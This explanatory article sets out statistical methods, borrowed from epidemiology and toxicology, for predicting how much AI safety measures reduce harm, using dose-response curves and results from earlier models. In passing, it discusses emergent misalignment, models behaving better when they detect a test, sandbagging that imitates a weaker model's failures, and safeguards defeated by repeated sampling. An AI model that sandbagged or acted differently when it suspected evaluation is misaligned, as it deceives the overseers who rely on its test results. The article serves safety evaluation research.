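# Estimating the effect of AI safety measures from tests of earlier models and assumed dose-response curves

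## What is being estimated, and why the data come from earlier systems

Developers often have to estimate how much a safety measure will reduce harm from an AI system before anyone has measured its effect on that system. A safety measure, or intervention, is any change meant to reduce such harm, such as extra training, a filter on requests, monitoring or a limit on access. To predict its effect, analysts take results from older models, assume a curve that links some measurable property of the system to harm, and read the new level of harm off the curve. The reasoning comes from toxicology and epidemiology, where such curves link the dose of a substance to the illness it causes.

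Suppose a developer is about to release a chatbot with a new filter that blocks requests for help with hacking. The developer has two years of misuse reports, all about an older model that ran without the filter. It wants to know how many incidents to expect from the new model with the filter on, and how many more there would be with it off.

Researchers at OpenAI have attempted part of such a prediction in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, had the unreleased model write the next reply, and counted the replies that showed any of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Across three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates in real use, but the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. Overall,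 the method did not beat the naive forecast that every rate would stay the same as under the previous model, although it did better for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. The method also requires a finished model, and it predicts how often the model will misbehave without estimating how much harm that will do in the world.

The developer's evidence can have two gaps, which require different assumptions. The first is that the filter has been tested on earlier systems but not on the new model. If it cut incidents by 60% on those systems, the developer might expect the same reduction on the new one. This requires a transfer assumption, which is the claim that a stated feature of the effect (here the ratio of harm with the filter to harm without it) is the same in the new system as in the earlier ones. The second gap is that the filter itself is new,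 but earlier systems show how harm varies with something it changes, such as the number of harmful requests that get a useful answer. The developer can then test how much the filter changes that number and use the curve relating it to harm to estimate the change in harm. The curve is needed only when the filter has no track record, and if the model is new as well, the analyst must also assume that the old curve still holds.

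### Dose, response and the basic formula

The dose is the measurable quantity that the safety measure changes and that is assumed to cause harm. The response is the resulting harm, or a measured stand-in for it. A dose-response curve f gives the expected response f(D) at each dose D. Its functional form is the mathematical family it belongs to, which may be linear, threshold (no harm below a certain dose), power-law, exponential, or logistic (S-shaped). Residual risk is the risk that remains once the measure is in place.

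A capability score is easily mistaken for the response. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, define risk as a combination of the likelihood and severity of harm, and they insist that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not its output. A score on a hacking test might therefore serve as a dose, but hardly as a response, and even as a dose it can be the wrong choice. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, gave four models, all now old, a set of chemistry questions relevant to weapons, then rewrote the questions as requests an attacker might make. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both got 70–75% of the questions right, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Because these are different models, the gap does not measure the effect of any one safeguard.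 It does suggest that a knowledge score would be a useless dose for a measure that works by refusal, because the score could stay the same while compliance fell sharply. Bowen and colleagues want developers to test every model before and after applying safety measures, which would supply the two doses the calculation needs.

Doses differ between users, so expected harm is an average over the whole distribution of doses:

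expected harm = E[f(D)]

Here E stands for the average over users (or over conversations or attempts, depending on the unit of the dose). The effect of the measure is the difference between two such averages:

effect = E[f(D_before)] − E[f(D_after)]

The second term is the residual risk. The analyst applies the curve to each dose before averaging, because on any curve that bends, the harm at the average dose differs from the average harm. Both terms use the same f, so the formula assumes that the measure changes harm only by changing the dose. If the filter drives determined attackers to a rival's unfiltered model, the formula omits the harm they do there.

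For deliberate misuse, the response can be split into factors. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) calculate the expected harm of each type of attack by multiplying the number of attempts per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the harm per success. They then subtract the same product for a world without AI and add up the differences. A safety measure could act on any of the three factors. To compare ways of releasing a model, they use a single multiplier, which is 1 when anyone can reach the model through a public API and smaller when access is restricted. This is in effect a dose-response curve that runs in a straight line through zero, with exposure as the dose. They call it a simplifying assumption and describe their parameter values as their own illustrative priors.

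### The share of harm removed

Analysts often know how risk changes with dose better than they know its absolute level. Epidemiologists therefore work with the relative risk, RR, which is the risk at a given dose divided by the risk at a baseline dose, usually zero. Write f(D) as f(0) × RR(D), divide the effect of the measure by the current expected harm, and the unknown f(0) cancels. What is left is the potential impact fraction, or PIF, the share of expected harm that disappears when the doses shift:

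PIF = (E_obs[RR] − E_cft[RR]) / E_obs[RR]

"Obs" marks the currently observed distribution of doses, and "cft" marks the counterfactual distribution under the measure. *Nonparametric Estimation of the Potential Impact Fraction and the Population Attributable Fraction* (Chan, Zepeda-Tello and colleagues, 2022) gives the formula in this form, using the effect of sugary drinks on type 2 diabetes in Mexico as its running example.

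Suppose 90% of a chatbot's users are casual and 10% are persistent. Let the dose, D, be the number of harmful requests per month that the chatbot answers in full, and let the relative risk be RR = 1 + 0.5 × D. A new filter stops the casual users completely, but the persistent users mostly get around it.

| Group | Share | Dose before | Dose after | RR before | RR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
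| Casual | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Persistent | 0.1 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

The average relative risk is 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.95 before the filter and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.40 after it. The potential impact fraction is 0.55 / 1.95, or about 28%. If these users now cause 1,000 incidents a year, the filter prevents some 282 of them and leaves a residual risk of 718. The average dose, meanwhile, fell from 1.9 to 0.8, which is a drop of 58%. Harm fell by half as much because a user with a dose of zero still has a relative risk of 1: some people would have caused an incident without any help from the chatbot. A developer that reported the fall in answered requests as though it were the fall in harm would have claimed twice the true effect. (With a curve that bends upward the answer would change again.)

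Chan and colleagues attach demanding conditions to the formula. The relative risks must be causal. People at different doses must be comparable in other respects, at least after adjustment. The data must include people at every dose the calculation uses, and a given dose must mean the same thing however it comes about. This last condition is the difficult one for AI, because ten answers from last year's model and ten from this year's may be counted as the same dose without being equivalent.

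The result can also depend mostly on the tail of the distribution. If consumption of sugary drinks follows a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of very heavy drinkers, and risk grows exponentially with consumption, the average relative risk is infinite and the calculated share of diabetes cases caused by the drinks is 100%. Cutting the distribution off at 25 units lowers that share to about 50%, but cutting it off at 40 gives 80%, and the formula provides no basis for choosing between them. Misuse of AI may well have such a tail, made up of a few users who try thousands of times.

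### A substance that changes every few months

Toxicologists draw dose-response curves to decide how much of a drug or pollutant people can safely take in. Radiation regulators faced a problem closer to the present one, because at low doses the extra cancers are too few to observe. They extended a straight line downward from high doses, an assumption known as the linear no-threshold model. Epidemiologists applied the same reasoning to whole populations and to exposures such as tobacco and air pollution. In all these fields, people estimate the benefit of a protective rule without waiting to count the cases it prevents, and the developer with the filter wants to do the same.

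Unlike arsenic, an AI model can change between one observation and the next because it gets updated. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026), which proposes studying AI with the tools of environmental epidemiology, makes this point and notes that the most rigorous studies concern models that newer ones have since surpassed. A chatbot also adapts to the person using it, so "daily use" is a different exposure for each user. The paper adds that the dose-response curve may change direction, with benefits at moderate levels of use and harm at the extremes. It is a research agenda and contains no fitted curve for AI.

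How much of the old evidence still applies after an update probably depends on what the evidence is about. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), a paper on school trials of a tutoring program, separates the underlying technology, which changes fast, from functions such as diagnostic feedback, which change more slowly, and from the teaching aim, which may hardly change at all. A similar distinction plausibly applies to safeguards, since the model behind a filter changes with each release but the filter's job of stopping certain requests does not. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) is stricter. It says that task definitions and scoring procedures can often carry over to a new version, but that claims about a model's outputs need fresh evidence after any material change, and that rapid turnover does not make the old evidence "applicable by default". That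 seems right as a rule about the burden of proof, but it does not help a developer who has to decide before fresh evidence exists.

### Why direct evidence comes late

Studies with human participants are slow. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) from June to August 2025 and published it the following February. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) suggests that such delays are common. It covers 40 studies published between July 2025 and July 2026. Across the studies, the newest model tested had a median age of 281 days at publication, and 395 days in the journal articles. In 35 of the 40, at least one of the model families tested already had a public successor. Iacono picked the studies for variety and coded them alone, with AI assistance, so the figures describe only those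 40. Even without delays, a trial supports only narrow conclusions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises readers to treat a single trial as information about one specific configuration of model, task and users.

The effect of a safety measure on a rare harm can be measured directly only after the model has been in wide use, if at all. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing even one such failure. To show with conventional statistical confidence that a safety measure halves this rate, a developer would need about 450 million conversations with the measure and as many without it.

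Developers can sometimes test a model before its release. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study that used an unreleased frontier model to measure uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing a task that is due to access to an AI system. The tasks concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The organisers invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable teams across the four domains. Few developers could repeat a study of this size for every release. Developers may also have to choose which safeguards to build while the model is still being planned, when no such study is possible.

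Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a regression that would predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, with weights learned from trials of older models. Here the benchmark scores are the dose, uplift is the response, and the relationship is assumed to be linear. They have not fitted the regression, and doing so would be hard with the data they found. Of the nine public evaluations in their literature review, four give no uplift ratio, and the other five yield nine ratios spread over four different tasks. For a more cautious approach in medical AI, *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) reports that researchers can bound a new model's effect using trials of its predecessors, provided that they can compare the models' predictions. This gives a range rather than a point estimate, but it can be computed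 only once the new model exists.

### The four steps of the calculation

This calculation combines parts of AI risk modelling and forecasts like OpenAI's with parts of epidemiology and toxicology, and no single established method goes by its name. Touzet and colleagues still list validated mappings from laboratory tests to real-world risk as a task for future research. The analyst first chooses a dose and measures how much the safety measure changes it. The next step, transfer, is to argue that an effect or a curve from earlier systems holds for the new one. The analyst then uses the curve, which may come from trials or expert judgement, to convert the new doses into harm. If those doses lie outside the range over which the curve was fitted, the result is an extrapolation. Where several curves fit about equally well, the analyst can choose one or combine their predictions with weights, which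 statisticians call model averaging.

The last step is to state the uncertainty, which must cover the choice of dose, the transfer of results from earlier models and the choice of curve, as well as the statistical error in the curve's parameters. An accurate forecast is weaker evidence for these choices than it seems, because separate errors can partly cancel. Williams and colleagues broke down their forecast errors by source and found that flaws in the simulated environment and the use of conversations from an older model could push a forecast in opposite directions.

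## Defining the dose and measuring how far a safety measure moves it

A useful dose must be a cause of the harm, because reducing something that is only correlated with harm may not reduce the harm itself. Evaluators must also be able to measure the dose the same way on the earlier systems and the new one. Four quantities are plausible candidates, and each requires a different assumption about how harm occurs.

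### Four candidate doses

A capability score is the share of test questions that a model answers correctly. Developers can lower it by removing knowledge, for example by filtering texts about pathogens out of the training data. An analyst who uses it as the dose assumes that a more capable model makes its users more able to do damage. Such scores are easy to obtain, and experts often start from them when they estimate risk. However, safeguards that work by refusal barely change the scores, as the comparison of GPT-4o and o1 suggested.

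The rate of a harmful behaviour, such as the share of dangerous requests that a model answers, is closer to the harm. Refusal training and output filters both lower it. The usual assumption is that each harmful reply does about as much damage as any other, so harm grows in proportion to their number. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm. In their review of 210 safety benchmarks, they found that 166 rely mainly or wholly on pass-fail rates and only 36 distinguish between levels of severity.

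A benchmark rate also doesn't reflect how often real users make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by the frequency of such requests in real chats. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, failed to refuse 4.9% of requests for hateful content and 2.2% of requests about self-harm, a ratio of roughly two to one. The correction raised the ratio to about six to one, because users ask for hateful content more often.

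A less familiar dose is the strength of a trait, such as malice. Researchers record a model's internal activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) during malicious and benign replies, and take the average difference between the two as a direction. The dose is how far the activations lie along that direction. Training can weaken the trait, and so can steering, which adds or subtracts a multiple of the direction while the model runs. In experiments, that multiple can itself be the dose. Researchers who use this kind of dose assume that one trait drives many kinds of bad behaviour, so that weakening it reduces them all.

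The dose can be the number of uses, counted as messages, attempts or actions. Usage caps and account bans reduce this number without changing the model. An analyst who chooses this dose assumes that each use adds a chance of harm. An AI agent carries out long tasks by itself, so one task can contain many uses. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that long-horizon models have more opportunities to take unwanted actions because they are persistent.

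### From percentages to a common scale

Even when a benchmark measures the right thing, its percentage scores are a poor measure of dose. Two models that both score 99% may differ greatly in ability, because the test has no harder questions to separate them. Equal gains in ability also produce unequal gains in score. Suppose that scores follow the S-shaped logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x is the model's ability minus the difficulty of the test. As x rises from 0 to 4 in steps of one, the score goes from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. An analyst who fits a straight line to the percentages treats the step from 50 to 73 as about eight times as large as the step from 95 to 98, although ability rose by the same amount in both.

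Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, works backwards from the scores to the abilities. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that model m passes item j is

P(pass) = σ(a_j × (θ_m − b_j))

where θ_m is the model's ability, b_j is the item's difficulty, and a_j is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty passes it half the time. Because abilities and difficulties share one scale, an analyst can compare two models that took different tests, provided that enough other models took both.

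*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of this formula that treats each whole benchmark as one item, fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The estimated abilities were 1.60 for GPT-4, 1.77 for GPT-4o and 2.65 for GPT-5. The zero and the unit of this scale are arbitrary, since adding a constant to every ability and difficulty, or rescaling them all and adjusting the slopes to match, leaves the predicted scores unchanged. The researchers fixed both using one old benchmark, WinoGrande. Only the differences between models can therefore be used as changes in dose, and it makes no sense to call GPT-5 66% more capable than GPT-4.

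Ho and colleagues gave the unit practical meaning by relating ability to the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The fit was fairly good (R² = 0.85), and one extra unit of ability corresponded to tasks about 40 times as long. The scale is less reliable at its upper end because almost every model scored near zero on the newest benchmarks, so the difficulty estimates for those benchmarks are imprecise and probably too high. A single number also doesn't fully describe a model's ability. Claude models, for example, did better than their overall ability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images.

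A single number seems to be an even worse measure of safety. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Rivera, Shah and colleagues fitted item response models to results from eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 language models. They needed three factors to explain most of the differences between language models: strictness of refusal, truthfulness, and the handling of requests whose harm depends on context. A measure that makes a model refuse more might not change the other two, so an overall safety score would not show which dose had changed.

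The method needs so few test items that a developer could measure the dose before and after every change. For several of the benchmarks, Rivera and colleagues could recover the full score from about ten items, a reduction of 97–99%, by choosing each item in light of the model's earlier answers. But they first removed the items on which all models behaved alike, because such items cannot help to rank the models. The removed items may include requests that every model so far has refused. If a new model complied with one of those requests, its measured dose would not change.

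### Doses that mislead

In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned (trained further) on narrow harmful data, such as code with hidden security flaws, can begin to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. How openly harmful the data are is a poor measure of the dose here, although a developer might plausibly expect more openly harmful data to cause more misalignment, and so filter out the most blatant examples.

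Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, checked this expectation on the open model Qwen2.5-32B. They rated four training sets for explicit harmfulness, retrained all of the model's weights on each, and asked the resulting models eight open-ended questions. Insecure code, rated 38.1, led to misaligned answers 0.1% of the time. Bad medical advice, rated 48.0, led to 21.7%. The rate then fell to 13.9% for risky financial advice, rated 53.1, and to 6.4% for dangerous advice on extreme sports, rated 66.1. An analyst with only the code and medicine results who drew a straight line through them would have predicted about 61% for sports.

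The four training sets differ in subject as well as explicitness, so comparing them is more like comparing four drugs than four doses of one drug. For that reason, and because the researchers did only one training run per set, the result does not show that making a given training set more explicit makes it safer. The researchers think the effect depends on how close the training task is to broad misalignment in the model's internal representation, and on how much of the model the training can change. Training on insecure code had almost no effect when they retrained all the weights, but 3.4% of answers were misaligned when they trained only a small addition to the weights.

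Drake and Eberstadt also found that suppressing a trait can strengthen the behaviour it drives. They fine-tuned a smaller version of the model on bad medical advice while steering it away from the direction for misalignment. Misaligned answers rose from 24% to 50% in all three repetitions, whereas steering in random directions left the rate at or below its normal level. They attribute the rise to training compensating for the steering by building the trait in more strongly. But removing the direction from an already trained 32B model cut misaligned answers from about 21% to 10%. The potential impact fraction requires a given dose to have the same effect however it comes about, and here whether the intervention raised or lowered misalignment depended on its timing.

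Sometimes the dose is sound but researchers count the response in a misleading way. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, added a set of misalignment directions to the activations of Qwen2.5-14B, a model with no harmful fine-tuning. As the dose increased, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%. At still higher doses the measured rate fell, because an answer counted as misaligned only if it was also coherent, and most answers were now gibberish. At the first dose after the 45.4% peak, 87% of the answers that were still coherent were misaligned.

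The measured rate is the share of answers that are coherent multiplied by the share of coherent answers that are misaligned. If a fifth of the answers were coherent and 87% of those were misaligned, the measured rate would be about 17%. The fall in the measured rate at high doses is real in the sense that incoherent answers probably harm nobody. But a safety measure that partly reduced such a high dose would make more answers coherent and so increase the count of misaligned ones. Evaluators can avoid this confusion by reporting both shares.

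### Noise, bad labels and models that recognise a test

Every measured dose contains some random error. If a developer sends 300 test prompts to a model that misbehaves 1% of the time, the standard error of the measured rate is about 0.6 percentage points, more than half of the rate itself. When an analyst fits a line to doses measured with such error, the slope comes out too flat. It shrinks by the factor

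λ = variance of the true doses / (variance of the true doses + variance of the error)

provided that the error is independent of the true dose and of the harm. Suppose that each point of true dose causes 2 incidents, that true doses vary across the earlier systems with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that the test adds error with a standard deviation of 5. Then λ = 100/125 = 0.8, and the fitted slope is 1.6 incidents per point. A safety measure that lowers the true dose by 10 points would prevent 20 incidents, but the analyst would predict 16. That mistake is on the cautious side. If the new system's dose goes up instead, the same flat slope understates the danger.

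Analysts can correct the slope if they know λ, which they can estimate by measuring the same dose twice. Drake and Eberstadt did something similar for their trait directions. Directions they computed from two random halves of the answers agreed almost perfectly (a reliability of about 0.98), but when they repeated the whole training with a different random seed, the similarity between the resulting directions was only 0.75 to 0.84, where 1 means identical. Repeating a test on one trained model would not have revealed this larger source of variation.

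More data does not reduce systematic error. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used the fitted models to find test items with wrong answer keys. In one safety item, about why brown rice cannot speak correct English, the reply marked correct gives an invented slang meaning for the phrase, while the reply that the question makes no sense is marked wrong. Models that grade answers also introduce errors. Nadaf's grader scored alignment on a scale from 0 to 100 but used only about ten distinct values, so the number of answers below his cut-off of 30 depended largely on how often it gave one particular score.

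A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. For example, a safety measure might lower the true rate of harmful compliance from 4% to 2%. In tests, the old model might comply 3% of the time and the updated model, which recognises more of the tests, only 0.5%. Evaluators would then report a fall of 83% when the true fall is 50%. If recognition had lowered both rates in the same proportion, the reported percentage fall would have been right, but the difference in percentage points would still have been too small.

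Realistic test material reduces this problem. When Williams and colleagues ran simulations that replayed real conversations, models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as they do in actual use, unlike in traditional evaluations. Rivera and colleagues report that item response theory can detect naive sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. A model that imitated a weaker model's pattern of failures would presumably be much harder to catch.

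### The number of uses

Suppose each use of a system has a probability q of producing a harmful output, and a person uses it k times. If the uses are independent, the chance that none produces a harmful output is (1 − q)^k, so the chance of at least one harmful output is 1 − (1 − q)^k. With q = 1% and k = 100, this is 63%. The expected number of harmful outputs is a different quantity, k × q, which here equals 1. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) conflate the two in a footnote to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, about a system with a million queries a day and a one-in-a-million risk per query. Such a system produces one harmful output a day on average, but the chance of at least one on any given day is again 63%.

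People ask for different things, so q varies between them. The chance for a randomly chosen person is then

P(at least one harmful output in k uses) = 1 − E[(1 − q)^k]

where E is the average over people. Let q follow a Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution, which has the same mean of 1% but is very uneven: about half of the people have a q below 1 in 10,000, and about 2% have a q above 10%. For this distribution, E[(1 − q)^k] equals the product of (9.9 + i)/(10 + i) for i from 0 to k − 1. With k = 100 the product is 0.78, and the chance of at least one harmful output is only 22%. The expected number per person is still 1, so the people who get any harmful outputs get between four and five each on average.

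Now suppose that a safety measure halves every q.

| Uses | q = 1% for everyone | After halving | q varies, mean 1% | After halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% | 22% | 17% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 37% | 33% |

For a single use, the measure removes half of the risk. Over 100 uses, it removes 38% of the risk if everyone has the same q and 23% if q varies. Over 1,000 uses, it removes less than 1% if everyone has the same q and about 12% if q varies, because anyone with a substantial q will probably see a harmful output anyway. Capping everyone at 50 uses instead of 100 would have almost the same effect as halving q. These figures are for the chance of at least one harmful output, which is the right response to measure if a single success is enough for a catastrophe. If each harmful output does separate damage, the expected number of them matters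 more, and halving q halves that number however many uses there are.

The 22% also depends on q being fixed for each person. If everyone's requests varied so much that each use was in effect a fresh draw from the same distribution, the unevenness would make no difference and the answer would return to 63%. Most evaluations report an average rate per reply, which is the same in both cases. To distinguish them, a developer needs records that follow the same users over time.

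Angell and colleagues gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, choosing the most likely word at every step, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%. A safeguard that looks nearly perfect on one try may therefore offer little protection against someone willing to ask thousands of times.

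### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

The most dangerous requests are often too rare to turn up in a test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) introduces a way to estimate how risky the worst of the unseen requests will be.

The method starts with the elicitation probability of a request, the chance p that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This is the q of the previous formula, measured for a request instead of a person. A request that has not yet produced a bad answer can still have a p of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000, and these small values help predict the larger ones to come.

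The researchers convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. They then rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of requests that score above ψ becomes a straight line once ψ is large enough. If ψ(n) is the score that only one request in n exceeds, then

log(1/n) = a × ψ(n) + b

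The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set, extends the line to a larger n, and converts the result back into a probability.

For example, if the riskiest request in 100 has p = 0.01% and the riskiest in 1,000 has p = 0.1%, −log p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, or to 0.75 times its earlier value. A straight-line extrapolation multiplies it by 0.75 again for every further tenfold increase in requests. The riskiest request in 10,000 should therefore have a p of about 0.6%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 2%.

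To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast results for sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. The target models, all now old, were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before safety training. In most of the experiments, p was the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but is only a stand-in for useful help.

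For the riskiest request in the larger set, the new method's forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a log-normal curve to all the requests, was off by 2.4 orders, or a factor of about 250. The new method came within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure and the 1.7 average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The absolute errors were small, under 0.02, because most of the probabilities were tiny. The new method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve, a difference that should matter to a developer deciding on a release.

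Forecasts of other quantities were somewhat better. The average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude for the share of requests whose p exceeds a set threshold, and 1.3 for the chance of at least one harmful output when each request gets one answer, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 and 2.5 for the log-normal curve. In a smaller and more realistic experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled full answers and checked them for a key term. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest request would succeed more often than not.

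The tests leave two large gaps. Real deployments involve millions or billions of requests, but the researchers extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude because they needed to check their forecasts against the true answer. They also drew the test requests and the "deployment" requests from the same source. Attackers adapt to new safeguards, so a forecast based on earlier requests may fail when a developer wants to estimate a safeguard's effect.

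Later work has mostly improved the measurement of p. Angell and colleagues object that Jones and colleagues had to rely on hand-crafted stand-ins for the risk of a request. They estimate p directly by steering a copy of the model until it often gives harmful answers, sampling from that copy, and weighting each answer by how likely the original model was to give it relative to the copy. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force. With these estimates, extreme value theory also accurately forecast average and worst-case harm on held-out requests. They also found that innocent rewordings of a request could change its p by several orders of magnitude, which suggests that a test set needs many versions of each request.

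*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats tail extrapolation as a tool for anticipating when rare failures will emerge at scale, and proposes more precise estimates of individual probabilities as inputs to it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that simulated deployment, the method of Williams and colleagues, loses resolution as events become very rare. Simulation therefore suits doses based on behaviour common enough to count, and tail extrapolation suits doses based on rarer behaviour. In this literature, only the simulated forecasts have so far been compared with counts from real use. Making a similar comparison for the tail forecasts would be more useful than running further tests on generated requests.

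### A measured change in dose: sensitive conversations in ChatGPT

In October 2025, OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of how far a safety measure had moved a dose in real use. The company had updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, to respond better to users in distress, with advice from more than 170 clinicians. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that undesired replies, defined as those that do not fully comply with OpenAI's own guidelines for such conversations, fell by 65–80%. OpenAI measured the change in three ways, which gave quite different results.

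| Subject | Fall in real use | Failures on a hard test, before and after | Fall in test failures | Fall against GPT-4o, rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 73% to 8% | 89% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 23% to 9% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 50% to 3% | 94% | 42% |

The columns are not directly comparable, since the clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, not the previous GPT-5. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the hard tests around cases that existing models were handling badly, and the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Choosing cases this way makes the old model look worse than it was and so tends to exaggerate the improvement. The figures from real use are the best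 of the three for predicting what happens to users, but they depend on detecting rare events. OpenAI estimates that only 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning, and for events this rare even an accurate detector may flag more false cases than true ones.

These figures describe what the model wrote. OpenAI did not report whether fewer users harmed themselves, sought help sooner or recovered faster, so the 65% is a change in dose. Estimating the change in harm would require a curve that relates undesired replies to outcomes, and the reduction in harm could be well above or below 65%. If most of the harm came from a few very bad replies that the update did not prevent, harm would hardly fall. If a user came to harm only after two independent undesired replies in a row, the chance of such a pair would fall by 88%, since 0.35 × 0.35 is about 0.12. If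 a single undesired reply were enough, and a user received 100 replies that each had a 1% chance of being undesired before the update, the user's total risk would fall from 63% to 30%, a reduction of about half.

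## Carrying a safety measure's effect from earlier systems to a new one

Suppose a safety measure cut the rate of a harmful outcome from 10% to 2% on an earlier system. The new system produces the same outcome 40% of the time without the measure, and nobody has yet tested it with the measure on. The predicted rate with the measure on depends on which feature of the old result the analyst expects to stay the same.

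| Held constant | Value on the earlier system | Prediction for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 2% / 10% = 0.2 | 0.2 × 40% = 8% |
| Odds ratio | 0.184 | about 11% |
| Risk difference | 8 percentage points | 40% − 8 points = 32% |

The odds of an outcome are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. On the earlier system, the measure cut the odds from 0.10/0.90 = 0.111 to 0.02/0.98 = 0.0204, which gives the odds ratio of 0.184. The new system starts at odds of 0.40/0.60 = 0.667. Multiplying by 0.184 gives odds of 0.122, or a probability of about 11%.

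All three assumptions fit the old result exactly, but the highest prediction is four times the lowest. Repeating the test on the earlier system would not show which assumption is right, because all three would also fit more precise values for the 10% and the 2%.

### What each choice assumes about the measure

A constant risk ratio suits a measure that stops the same share of harmful outcomes however common they are. A filter that catches 80% of dangerous replies cuts their rate from 10% to 2%, or from 40% to 8%, as long as the new model's dangerous replies are no harder to recognise.

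The ratio can also stay constant if the new system does more harm only because it is more capable. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, gave 23 language models planning tasks for robots, such as putting down a knife when a child is nearby. The share of tasks that a model completed safely was very close to the product of its ability to make a workable plan and its tendency to avoid danger. By the same logic, the share of workable but dangerous plans is roughly ability × (1 − avoidance). Suppose a measure raises avoidance from 50% to 90%. Dangerous plans then fall from 10% to 2% for a model that can plan 20% of the tasks, and from 40% to 8% for a model that can plan 80% of them, a fivefold reduction in both cases. Zhang and colleagues did not test such a measure, so this shows only how the ratio could stay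 constant.

A constant odds ratio suits a measure that shifts a model's general tendency by a fixed amount on the logistic scale (here, ln 0.184 = −1.69). Training that makes a model somewhat less likely to comply with every kind of request might work like this. The odds ratio and the risk ratio give nearly the same prediction for rare outcomes, but they diverge at high baseline rates. For a new system that starts at 90%, the risk ratio predicts 18% and the odds ratio predicts 62%.

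A constant risk difference makes sense when the measure removes one specific cause of harm that is equally common in both systems. A patch might block a single jailbreak (a trick for getting around a model's safeguards) that accounted for 8 of the original 10 percentage points. If the new system's extra 30 points come from a different weakness, the patch will lower its rate from 40% to 32%. The assumption cannot hold for a safer system with a baseline of 5%, since it would predict a rate of −3%.

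A prediction based on the risk ratio depends on whether the analyst counts harmful or harmless outcomes. The measure raised the share of harmless outcomes from 90% to 98%, a ratio of 1.089. If that ratio stays constant, the new system's harmless share rises from 60% to 65%, which leaves 35% harmful, compared with 8% when the analyst counts harmful outcomes. Using the odds ratio gives 11% harmful with either count.

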